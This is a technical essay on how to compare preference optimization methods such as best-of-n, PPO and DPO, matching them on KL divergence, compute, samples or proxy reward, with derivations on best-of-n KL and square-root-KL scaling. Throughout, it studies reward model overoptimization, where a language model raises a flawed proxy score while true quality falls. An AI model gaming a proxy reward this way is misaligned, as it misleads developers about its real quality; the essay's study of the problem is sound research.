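# Choosing the axis on which to match preference optimization methods: KL, compute, samples or reward

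## The four quantities that can be held equal

In preference optimization, developers train a language model that already writes fluent answers to produce the answers people prefer. They cannot ask a person about every answer, so they usually train the model to increase a score that a second, learned model assigns. That score has errors, and with enough optimization it keeps rising because of them while the answers get worse.

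Developers can apply the pressure in several ways. Suppose a laboratory tries two of them on the same starting model with the same flawed score, and people find the second model's answers worse. The second method may be more dangerous, or it may have run ten times as long, moved the model much further from its starting point, or reached a much higher score. Choosing between these explanations requires deciding what counts as "the same amount of optimization". The literature has four candidates: distance from the starting model, compute, the number of sampled answers, and the score reached. Which method looks safer can depend on which of these is held equal.

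### Base policy, proxy reward and gold reward

A policy is a rule, such as a language model, that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The base policy, written π₀, is the model before preference optimization. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes the standard way to score responses. The base policy was GPT-3 after fine-tuning on answers that paid labelers had written. Labelers then ranked four to nine model responses per prompt, and OpenAI used pairs of responses from these rankings to train a reward model, a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number as the score.

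Training fits the rewards to the labelers' choices by treating the difference between two responses' rewards as the log odds that a labeler prefers the first. A difference of 1 means a preference about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Adding five points to every reward changes none of these predictions, which is why Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that comparisons can identify only reward differences. The zero point is arbitrary, which causes trouble when someone subtracts one reward model's score from another's.

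The proxy reward is the score that a method optimizes, and the gold reward is whatever an experiment treats as the truth. Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. This design lets researchers measure the "true" quality of any response, but it hides whatever the gold model gets wrong about people, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation.

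Overoptimization is the regime in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that an overoptimized model has improved at the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy was the wrong target. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats overoptimization as an event in which expected proxy reward rises and expected true reward falls between two successive points of a run. This excludes some behavior that most people would call gaming, such as a trick that raises the score without changing quality.

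### How each method applies pressure

Best-of-n does not change the model's weights, so nothing carries over from one prompt to the next. For each prompt, it samples n responses from the base policy, scores them with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Every answer a user sees is therefore a sample from the base policy, and an error in the reward model does harm only if one of the n responses triggers it.

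Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that does change the weights. Training begins with a copy of the base policy and then loops:

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. A further network, the value function, estimates what score to expect.
4. An update makes responses that beat the estimate more probable and the others less so.

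*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) added a clip to the last step, which removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set fraction in one update. Because the clip compares the new policy only with the one just before the update, many small updates can still move the policy far from the base policy.

A KL penalty supplies the missing tie. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x with

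r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the policy in training and β is the KL coefficient. With β at 0.05, a response that has become twenty times as probable as it was under the base policy loses about 0.15 points of reward. Without the penalty, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, however strange that response is. With it, the ideal is the tilted policy, which multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. PPO only approximates either ideal. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their PPO runs, while InstructGPT used one, so "PPO" covers two rather different procedures.

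Direct alignment skips the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes the formula for the tilted policy and solves it for the reward, which equals β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Preferences depend only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels and the policy can serve as its own reward model. Training uses a fixed set of preference pairs, and the policy generates no responses. For each pair, the value of β · log(π/π₀) for the rejected response is subtracted from the value for the preferred one. The difference is treated as the log odds of the human choice, and the weights are adjusted to make that choice more likely. Pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly count for more.

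This method is DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) group it with IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference. Rafailov et al. concede that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for these methods, since they have no separate proxy to exploit, and measure quality by GPT-4's verdicts instead.

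### The four axes

**KL divergence.** The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimized policy π from the base policy is

KL(π‖π₀) = the average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], over prompts x and over responses y drawn from π

KL is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that kept only the best 5% of the base policy's responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged, would have a KL of log 20, or about 3 nats. The order of the two policies matters because the average is taken over what the optimized policy writes, so responses it has made common count far more than those it has dropped. If the optimized policy π can write something that the base policy π₀ cannot, the divergence is infinite. Scaling studies usually plot the square root of KL, for reasons given in a later section.

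Researchers who match on KL treat departure from the base policy as the scarce resource. Gao and colleagues speak of KL as "a resource to be spent", and Aouad and colleagues use a KL budget as their measure of optimization effort. The case for this is that the reward model usually learned from responses close to the base policy's own, so its scores are less trustworthy further out. But KL measures only the size of a change, not its direction. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL without improving the reward, while a very small change in the right direction can greatly alter behavior at low KL. KL is also averaged over prompts, so a shift of 1 nat on every prompt and a shift of 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred both come to 1 nat.

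**Compute.** Compute is measured in floating-point operations or, more loosely, GPU-hours, and the scarce resource is hardware. Both training and use require it. PPO needs a lot of compute to train because, as Liu and colleagues note, it has to keep sampling from the current policy, updating it and re-estimating values. Direct alignment needs only passes over stored pairs. Best-of-n needs no policy training, but every query requires n generations and n scorings, which Rafailov and colleagues in the DPO paper consider impractical even for moderate n. A comparison at equal total compute therefore has to assume a number of queries, since a training run that adds a lot of compute per query over a thousand queries adds almost none over a billion. Compute also doesn't measure what the optimization achieved, since a badly tuned run uses as much as a good one.

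**Samples.** The unit here is the completion, or one full response. For a fair comparison with PPO, *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a new way of improving a policy with a reward model, recommends using the same reward model, the same prompts and a "matched generation budget". Completions can be counted at the point of use, where best-of-n draws n per prompt and a trained policy draws one, or during training. Ziegler and colleagues trained with 2 million episodes, each a prompt with one response, and *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports runs of up to 200,000. These totals are hard to compare with best-of-64, because its 64 completions serve a single prompt, while training episodes shape every later answer. DPO draws no completions during training, although someone had to generate its pairs beforehand.

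Counting completions also ignores their length (24 tokens in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, far more in modern chat) and how much the method learns from each. The human comparisons used to train the reward model are counted separately. They partly determine how flawed that model is as a proxy, so a fair test keeps them fixed whichever axis it uses.

**Achieved proxy reward** is measured in points on the reward model's scale. Optimization produces proxy reward, whereas it uses up the other three quantities. Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as a measure of optimization because the methods directly optimize it. Matching on it shows how much real quality comes with a given amount of apparent quality. This is close to a developer's position, since the proxy is often the only score available in deployment. The match ignores the compute, samples and KL divergence used to reach the score.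 It also requires one reward model for both methods and a score that both can reach. Direct alignment methods are hard to compare this way. A researcher can score a DPO model with a separate reward model, but DPO never optimized that score, so only the other method had the chance to exploit the reward model.

### Settings and outcomes

Experimenters choose n, a KL coefficient, or a number of training steps, and most of the quantities above follow from those choices. In best-of-n, n is the sample count, and it also fixes the KL in advance, to a close approximation, by a formula derived in the next section. For the trained methods, experimenters have to measure the KL after training.

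Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, "making them hard to compare". In some experiments they therefore used a controller that adjusted β during training. It raised β by 2% at each adjustment when KL was 20% or more above its target, and lowered β in the same way when KL was too low. Later work mostly dropped the controller. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) fixes β at 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models, and notes that most recent implementations also keep it constant. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* describes choosing β ad hoc to reach a KL range that seemed reasonable.

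The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. Only the ratio r/β enters the tilted policy, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Training runs in two papers that both report β = 0.05 may therefore be under very different optimization pressure unless their rewards have the same spread.

The DPO paper's sentiment experiment is a good example of comparing methods by measured KL. It varied the target KL for PPO (3, 6, 9 and 12) and β for DPO (0.05 to 5), then measured each run's reward and KL every 100 training steps and plotted one against the other. The 2024 paper on direct alignment says its β values represent "KL budgets", which can be confusing because the same β led to different KL depending on the loss function and model size. Aouad and colleagues use "budget" more strictly, to mean a ceiling on the policy's average KL.

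### What "safer" can mean

The most direct meaning is higher gold reward at the matched point. Many readers will instead have in mind a smaller gap between proxy and gold reward. These two criteria can favor different methods. For example, suppose one method reaches a proxy reward of 2.0 and a gold reward of 1.2, while another reaches 1.0 and 0.7. The first gives better answers, but its proxy reward overstates their quality by more (0.8 versus 0.3).

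The gap between proxy and gold reward is meaningful only when both are on the same scale. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the base policy averages zero, gave the gold scores unit variance, and rescaled the proxies to match the gold model's confidence. Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since the base policy, to separate initial errors from errors that optimization amplified. Wahi also distinguishes the largest gap for any policy a method could reach, the gap the optimizer actually encounters, and the largest fall in true reward during optimization. A worst-case guarantee concerns the first, and an experiment usually measures the second.

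Another candidate meaning is that gold reward peaks later under one method, which gives the developer more room for error in deciding when to stop. But "later" refers to a position on some axis, so this meaning still requires choosing an axis on which to match the methods. The method that peaks later may also reach a lower gold reward.

Finally, "safer" can mean less harmful behavior, which none of the reward curves measures directly. The InstructGPT team first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether a response denigrates a protected class or contains violent content, and added public benchmarks for toxicity and bias. They also told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness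 and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Gao and colleagues took their gold model from that project, so a higher gold reward in their experiments mostly means that helpfulness-first labelers would have liked the response better. A method could therefore earn a higher gold reward while producing more harmful responses.

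## Theory of how much KL each method needs

Theory gives the minimum KL that a policy needs to reach a given average reward. The difference between this minimum and the KL of best-of-n at the same reward is the most KL that ideal reinforcement learning could save.

### The best-of-n formula

For a single prompt where no two responses have the same reward, a response's rank u is the probability that a fresh sample from the base policy scores no higher. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the base policy's samples. If every response is very improbable, which is usually true when responses are long, the ranks of base-policy samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

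Best-of-n returns the response with the highest of n such ranks. The highest rank falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives a density of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The base policy has a density of 1, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by this factor. With n = 4, the very best responses become four times as likely and a median response half as likely.

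KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u)

Under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ the average of log u is −1/n, and therefore

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL of best-of-n sampling depends only on n, not on the prompt, the language model or the reward model. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's Law* explains why log n is a good first guess. Taking the best of n samples resembles sampling from the top 1/n of the base policy's responses, which would give a KL of exactly log n. The true KL is almost 1 nat lower at large n, because the best of n samples falls outside the top 1/n about 37% of the time.

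| n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Average share of base responses beaten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

At large n, each additional nat of KL requires about 2.7 times as many samples. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same KL. In the same post, OpenAI warned that "not all nats are equal", because at small KL best-of-n produced more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning.

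OpenAI also gives a sample-efficient way to estimate gold reward at many values of n. The method draws N responses once, ranks them by proxy reward, and considers every possible subset of n responses. The response ranked k-th from the bottom has the highest proxy reward in C(k−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2, there are six pairs. The top response is highest in three of them, the second in two, and the third in one. The best-of-2 estimate is the average of the gold rewards with weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The same four responses also give estimates for n = 1, 3 and 4, so one large pool is enough to draw a whole best-of-n curve.

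### Where the formula overstates KL

Many papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound, and they give an example in which it fails badly. Suppose a model can write just two responses, each with probability 1/2, and the reward model prefers the second. Best-of-n returns the first only if all n samples are the first, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The true KL is

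log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ)

where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the entropy of a biased coin. At n = 4 this comes to 0.46 nats, against 0.64 from the formula. At n = 64 the true value is 0.69 and the formula gives 3.17. More samples cannot help, because best-of-n already returns the better response almost every time, and log 2 is the full cost of going from a half to certainty. The formula meanwhile grows without limit.

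The error comes from treating ranks as continuous. A response with probability 1/2 occupies half of the interval from 0 to 1, and the derivation counts a shift within that half as a change in the policy, even though the response is the same throughout. The overstatement equals the KL of these shifts, so it is small when each response has a very low probability.

Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 64 and δ of one in a million, that is 0.008 nats. For n = 60,000, the same bound requires δ of about one in a trillion. Responses of several hundred words easily meet this condition, but short factual answers don't. With Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already noticeably overestimated the KL at n of about 20. Beirami and colleagues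 picked these prompts by hand to show the effect. In one test, they also used the model's own likelihood as the reward, which makes the most probable response win and the error as large as possible. A reward for brevity produced similar curves.

Their alternative is an estimator that uses one further piece of information, the base policy's probability ε for the response that best-of-n returned. Let q = (1−ε)ⁿ, the chance that n samples would all miss that response. The estimate is

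q · [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1−q) · log[(1−q)/ε]

When nε is tiny, q is close to 1 and the estimate agrees with the old formula. When nε is large, q approaches 0 and the estimate approaches log(1/ε), the KL needed to make that response certain. In the two-response example at n = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, much closer to the true 0.46 than the old formula's value. Its average over many draws appears never to fall below the true KL, but this is a conjecture based on tens of thousands of random numerical tests. A single estimate can be far off if a rare, high-scoring response appears in some batches but not others.

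The formula can overstate the KL of best-of-n but never understate it, which matters for any comparison at equal KL. When a plot based on the formula places best-of-n too far to the right, best-of-n achieved its reward with less KL than the plot shows. Correcting the error can therefore only make best-of-n look more KL-efficient relative to a trained policy.

### The cheapest policy for a given reward

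The floor comes from the objective of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which is to maximize

(average reward under π) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

For a single prompt, the tilted policy is π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the sum of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses y. Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives r(y) = β · log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

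β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the tilted policy π* is the unique optimum, and any other policy's objective value is lower by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) replace the KL penalty with a hard ceiling. The optimal policy is still a tilted policy, with β chosen so that its KL equals the ceiling. They also show that any policy that stays within the ceiling and comes within ε of the best possible reward must be within ε/β nats of the tilted policy. This bound is strong when β is large, but at β = 0.05, a policy 0.1 points short of the optimum could still be 2 nats away.

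A related identity is more useful for comparing methods. The log ratio of π* to π₀ is r/β − log Z, which depends on the response only through its reward. Its average is therefore the same under any policy whose average reward matches that of π*. It follows that for every such policy π,

KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right is the minimum KL needed to reach the reward. The second is the excess KL, which equals the policy's divergence from the tilted policy.

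### What best-of-n costs compared with tilting

Suppose the base policy's rewards on a prompt follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write the KL of the tilted policy as its average reward divided by β, minus log Z. For normal rewards log Z is 1/(2β²), and tilting slides the bell curve up to a mean of 1/β without changing its width. Reaching a mean of m therefore costs m²/2 nats. Putting in the average reward of best-of-n gives the two costs of the same achievement:

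| n | Average reward reached | KL by best-of-n | KL by tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.56 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 5.25 |
| 60,000 | 4.27 | 10.0 | 9.1 |

Ideal reinforcement learning needs less KL than best-of-n to reach the same average reward in every case here, by between 9% and 17%. A tilted policy that used the 3.17 nats of best-of-64 would reach an average reward of 2.52 instead of 2.34. At n = 64, the gap in KL is 0.43 nats, which by the identity above is exactly the divergence of best-of-64 from the tilted policy with the same mean. Most of this gap arises because best-of-64 narrows the spread of rewards, which uses KL without raising the average. Its rewards have a standard deviation below 0.5, while those under the tilted policy keep a standard deviation of 1.

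The size of the saving depends on the upper tail of the rewards. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a heavier upper tail than the normal, tilting reaches the average reward of best-of-64 with 2.19 nats, about one nat less than best-of-64 needs. High rewards are then far enough apart that shifting a little probability toward the very best responses raises the average considerably. Best-of-n cannot take advantage of this because it uses only the order of the rewards, not the distances between them.

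Differences between prompts also favor tilting. Best-of-n has the same KL on every prompt, including those where all the responses are about equally good. A tilted policy with a single β concentrates its KL on the prompts where rewards vary most. For example, let rewards be normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half. Best-of-64 still has an average reward of 2.34 and a KL of 3.17 nats, but tilting now reaches the same average reward with 2.20 nats.

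### How close the two methods come

Several theorems put best-of-n much closer to the optimum than these examples do because of their assumptions. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, replace average reward with win rate, the probability that a response beats a fresh one from the base policy. They do so because comparisons between responses identify a reward only up to order-preserving transformations, which change the average reward but not any win rate. A response at rank u has a win rate of u, so the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL is a tilted policy that uses rank in place of reward. It multiplies base probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(c·u) for some constant c.

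Best-of-n multiplies them by n·uⁿ⁻¹ instead, and the two factors have similar shapes near u = 1. The win rate of best-of-n is n/(n+1). Gui and colleagues found that the win rate of the optimal policy with the same KL is always less than one percentage point higher. The gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy about 67.6%. At larger n they are nearly indistinguishable. To match the win rate of best-of-64, the optimal policy needs a KL of 3.17 nats, the same as best-of-64 to two decimal places.

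This does not contradict the 13% saving for normal rewards, because win rate hardly distinguishes among excellent responses. Moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th adds less than one percentage point of win rate but about 0.76 standard deviations of normal reward. PPO normally maximizes average reward rather than win rate, so the calculation with average reward better indicates what ideal PPO could save. The theorem also assumes that rewards have no ties and that the reward used to choose a response also determines which response wins. With a learned reward model, best-of-n is therefore a nearly optimal way to raise the win rate as measured by that model, but people may not prefer the same responses.

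Sampling methods do not all do so well. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with "rewind-and-repeat", which keeps sampling until a response clears a reward threshold. If a fraction w of the base policy's responses clear it, the method takes 1/w samples on average, costs log(1/w) nats and wins with probability 1 − w/2. Which of the two is better depends on the matching axis:

| Method | Average samples | KL (nats) | Loses to a base response |
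|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 3.17 | 1.5% |
| Threshold, equal samples | 64 | 4.16 | 0.8% |
| Threshold, equal KL | 24 | 3.17 | 2.1% |

The threshold method loses half as often at equal samples but more often at equal KL. Both policies are known exactly, so neither training nor measurement error can explain the reversal.

Yang and colleagues also show that best-of-n and the tilted policy are nearly equivalent, in the limit of very long responses. They assume that a response consists of m tokens, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that its reward is the sum of the tokens' rewards. They let n grow as exp(mδ), which allows δ nats of KL per token. As m increases, the KL between the two, divided by m, goes to zero.

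The argument uses the theory of large deviations, which describes how rare events happen. A batch of exp(mδ) samples should contain responses whose token frequencies have a probability of about exp(−mδ), but hardly any that are rarer. Among token frequencies this rare, those of the tilted distribution have the highest reward. The highest-reward response in a large enough batch therefore looks like a typical sample from the tilted policy. In an example with three possible tokens and m = 10, Yang and colleagues found that the average frequencies were already close to the tilted ones at n of about 3.

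Real language models violate the first assumption because each token depends on the ones before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) relaxes it to a Markov chain, in which the next token depends on a fixed window of earlier tokens, and reaches the same conclusion for rewards that add up over neighboring steps. Both versions assume that the reward is a sum of local terms, which may not hold for learned reward models because they judge a response as a whole. In both, n must also grow exponentially with response length. At 0.1 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens already needs about 22,000 samples. The guarantee is also for divergence per token, so the total over a long response may stay well above zero.

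Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that best-of-n and the tilted policy coincide exactly, even for short responses, when rewards have a maximum and the shortfall from it follows an exponential distribution. The reward is then a constant plus a multiple of log u, where u is the reward's quantile under the base policy. Exponentiating the reward gives a power of u, so tilting reweights the base probabilities in the same way as best-of-n. This may explain why Yang and colleagues, in simulations with random distributions over more than 1,000 responses, never found best-of-n more than 0.01 nats from the tilted policy for n up to 1,000. Their rewards were logarithms of random probabilities, which tend to have a long lower tail and a short upper one, as in the exact case. With normal rewards, the divergence at n = 64 is about forty times as large.

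### Sampling from something close to the tilted policy

Tilting needs less KL, but Khalaf and colleagues note that the constant Z makes the tilted policy hard to sample from directly. Choosing the next token correctly requires summing over every possible continuation of the text so far, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by training a network toward the tilted policy, and two variants of best-of-n avoid it by sampling.

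Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. As β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n, which always picks the highest-reward response. As n increases with β fixed, it approaches the tilted policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL between the two falls in proportion to 1/n, and that no faster rate holds in general. Adjusting both β and n gives finer control over the tradeoff between KL and reward than adjusting n alone. In the paper's example, soft best-of-n stays near the optimal curve at values of n where best-of-n is visibly below it.

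Aouad and colleagues use the same reweighting to stand in for ideal reinforcement learning in their scaling experiments. They draw 8,192 responses per prompt, treat the pool as if it were the whole base policy, and compute the KL exactly on the pool. The KL in such a simulation cannot exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats, which it reaches when all the probability is on a single response. More broadly, the base policy must give high-reward responses enough probability for them to turn up at all, a requirement that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) calls coverage.

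Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues propose, needs only one setting. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. Averaging the best-of-n factor over these random values of n gives

(1 + μu) · exp(μ(u − 1))

The best-of-Poisson density is almost an exponential tilt in u, differing only by the slowly varying factor 1 + μu. When Khalaf and colleagues matched best-of-Poisson and the tilted policy on average reward, their KL divergences differed by at most 0.007 nats.

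That figure assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Khalaf and colleagues say this loses little generality, because one can convert any reward into its rank. But the conversion changes the objective. A policy tilted by rank is the optimum for win rate, which differs from the policy PPO aims at when rewards are normal. Best-of-Poisson is therefore an excellent substitute for reinforcement learning on ranked rewards, but a rougher one on the reward model's own scale.

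### The difference that theory cannot supply

In all of these calculations, best-of-n needs at least as much KL as ideal reinforcement learning, and usually only a little more. In experiments, however, reinforcement learning has tended to need more KL than best-of-n. Yang and colleagues note that best-of-n often beats reinforcement learning on plots of reward against KL, even though the optimal policy must by definition do at least as well as any other at every KL. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO used far more KL than best-of-n.

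No property of the optimum can explain this, so the explanation must lie in how training reaches its policy. The identity for policies of equal reward shows how much KL is left to explain. Suppose rewards are standard normal and a trained policy reaches the average reward of best-of-64 after moving 10 nats from the base policy. The tilted policy with the same average reward is 2.75 nats from the base. The other 7.25 nats are the trained policy's divergence from the tilted one, which adds nothing to the average proxy reward.

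Training can build up such an excess in several ways. A run may stop long before it reaches its optimum. Without a KL penalty, nothing reverses changes that don't affect the reward, so accidental ones accumulate over thousands of updates. With a penalty, the optimizer relies on a KL estimate from a limited number of samples, and Gui and colleagues warn that it may exploit errors in that estimate. Best-of-n avoids all three problems because it has no training run and never estimates its own KL. The size of the excess in nats doesn't show whether it consists of inconsequential rephrasing or of changes that lower the gold reward while the proxy stays level.

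## Theory of the square-root KL axis

Scaling studies of overoptimization usually plot reward against d, the square root of KL, instead of KL. In April 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* still used KL to measure how much optimization a method had done. The same month, researchers at Anthropic reported that reward rose nearly linearly with √KL, and Gao and colleagues used √KL in their scaling laws later that year.

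### The observation behind the axis

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train seven language models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against a learned reward model. Their KL coefficient was 0.001, so small that they thought the KL penalty might be unnecessary, and KL typically stayed below 100 nats. Reward was approximately linear in √KL throughout training, and the lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel when all the models shared one reward model. They suggested that a developer could therefore forecast a large model's reward from its score before PPO and the slope of a small model's run.

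The reward in these plots was proxy reward. To look for overoptimization, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They optimized policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out score fell behind. A straight line in proxy reward is therefore not evidence that quality is still improving. Gao and colleagues nevertheless used d for gold reward as well, citing Bai and colleagues' point that KL is a quadratic measure of distance.

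### KL is quadratic in small changes

If a policy writes each of two responses with probability 1/2, moving 5 percentage points of probability to the better response gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats from the original policy, and moving 10 points gives 0.020 nats. Doubling the shift quadruples the KL but doubles the gain in average reward, so the gain is proportional to √KL.

The same holds for any smooth policy near its starting point. KL is zero at the base policy and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there and its slope is zero. For a small change δ in the parameters, the leading term is

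KL ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the response probabilities. Reward has no such minimum at the base policy, because nobody has yet optimized the base policy for it. It therefore changes in proportion to δ, and so in proportion to √KL.

This argument needs no assumption about how rewards are distributed, but it holds only for small changes. Bai and colleagues took the straight lines as a sign that most of training stays within that range. At 10 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is thousands of times as probable as it was under the base policy, but the change per token can still be small because KL adds up over tokens. Over a response of 200 tokens, 10 nats averages 0.05 nats per token, which is about the KL of a coin that lands heads 66% of the time from a fair coin.

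In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, the square root of KL, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

### A ceiling on the reward gain

At larger distances, the square root comes from an upper limit that applies to every policy. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives it from the entropy inequality, also called the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function f of the response,

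(average of f under π) ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + log(average of exp(f) under π₀)

With f = r/β, this is the fact from the previous section that no policy beats the tilted policy on the KL-regularized objective. To get the ceiling, let μ be the base policy's average reward, set f = t·(r − μ) for some positive number t, and divide by t:

gain ≤ KL/t + (1/t) · log(average of exp(t(r − μ)) under π₀)

The last term depends on how often the base policy produces very high rewards. Rewards are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, which means roughly that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that case

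gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, so the best choice is the one that makes the right side smallest, t = √(2·KL)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(KL/2), and

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL) = σ√2 · d

The upper bound is linear in d. Bai and colleagues had guessed that their line might be such a bound. Mroueh stresses that a better algorithm cannot exceed it, because the derivation does not depend on the method used to find the policy.

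For rewards between −B and B, Pinsker's inequality gives a similar limit. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses, and Pinsker's inequality caps it at √(KL/2). The gain is at most 2B times this distance, and therefore at most B√(2·KL). This limit is uninformative above 2 nats, because no gain can exceed 2B. Mroueh also considers bounded rewards unrealistic, because most reward models can output any number.

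Normally distributed rewards reach the sub-Gaussian upper bound exactly. As the previous section showed, tilting the distribution to raise the mean reward by m gives a KL of m²/2, so the gain is √(2·KL) at every value of KL.

### Best-of-n and the largest of n normal draws

Best-of-n comes close to the same line because the largest of n standard normal draws tends to lie near √(2 log n). This is the level that only one draw in n exceeds, since the chance that a draw exceeds a high level x is roughly exp(−x²/2). The KL of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so its reward grows approximately in proportion to d.

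| n | d | Average reward of best-of-n | Ceiling, √2 · d | √(2 log n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.88 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.27 | 4.47 | 4.69 |

Mroueh's ceiling is much tighter than the textbook estimate √(2 log n), especially at small n. The average reward per unit of d rises only from 1.29 to 1.35 across the table, so a plot of average reward against d would look nearly straight, with a very slight upward bend.

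Gao and colleagues' measurements curved the other way. Their best-of-n proxy scores were slightly concave in d, and a straight line fitted them badly. With PPO, proxy reward was roughly linear at large d but curved at low KL. One would expect a concave best-of-n curve if the upper tail of the rewards is shorter than a normal tail. Aouad and colleagues found some support for this in a different gold model. They chose four prompts without looking at the rewards, and all four reward distributions were skewed toward a long lower tail.

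Heavier upper tails bend the line upward. For "sub-gamma" rewards, whose tails lie between normal and exponential, Mroueh's ceiling has an extra term proportional to KL itself, which dominates at large distances. With exponential rewards, for example, an ideal tilted policy gains 4.1 standard deviations at 2.5 nats and 12.6 at 10 nats. Quadrupling the KL triples the gain instead of doubling it. (Heavy tails in the proxy's errors are more dangerous, and the next section calculates their effect.)

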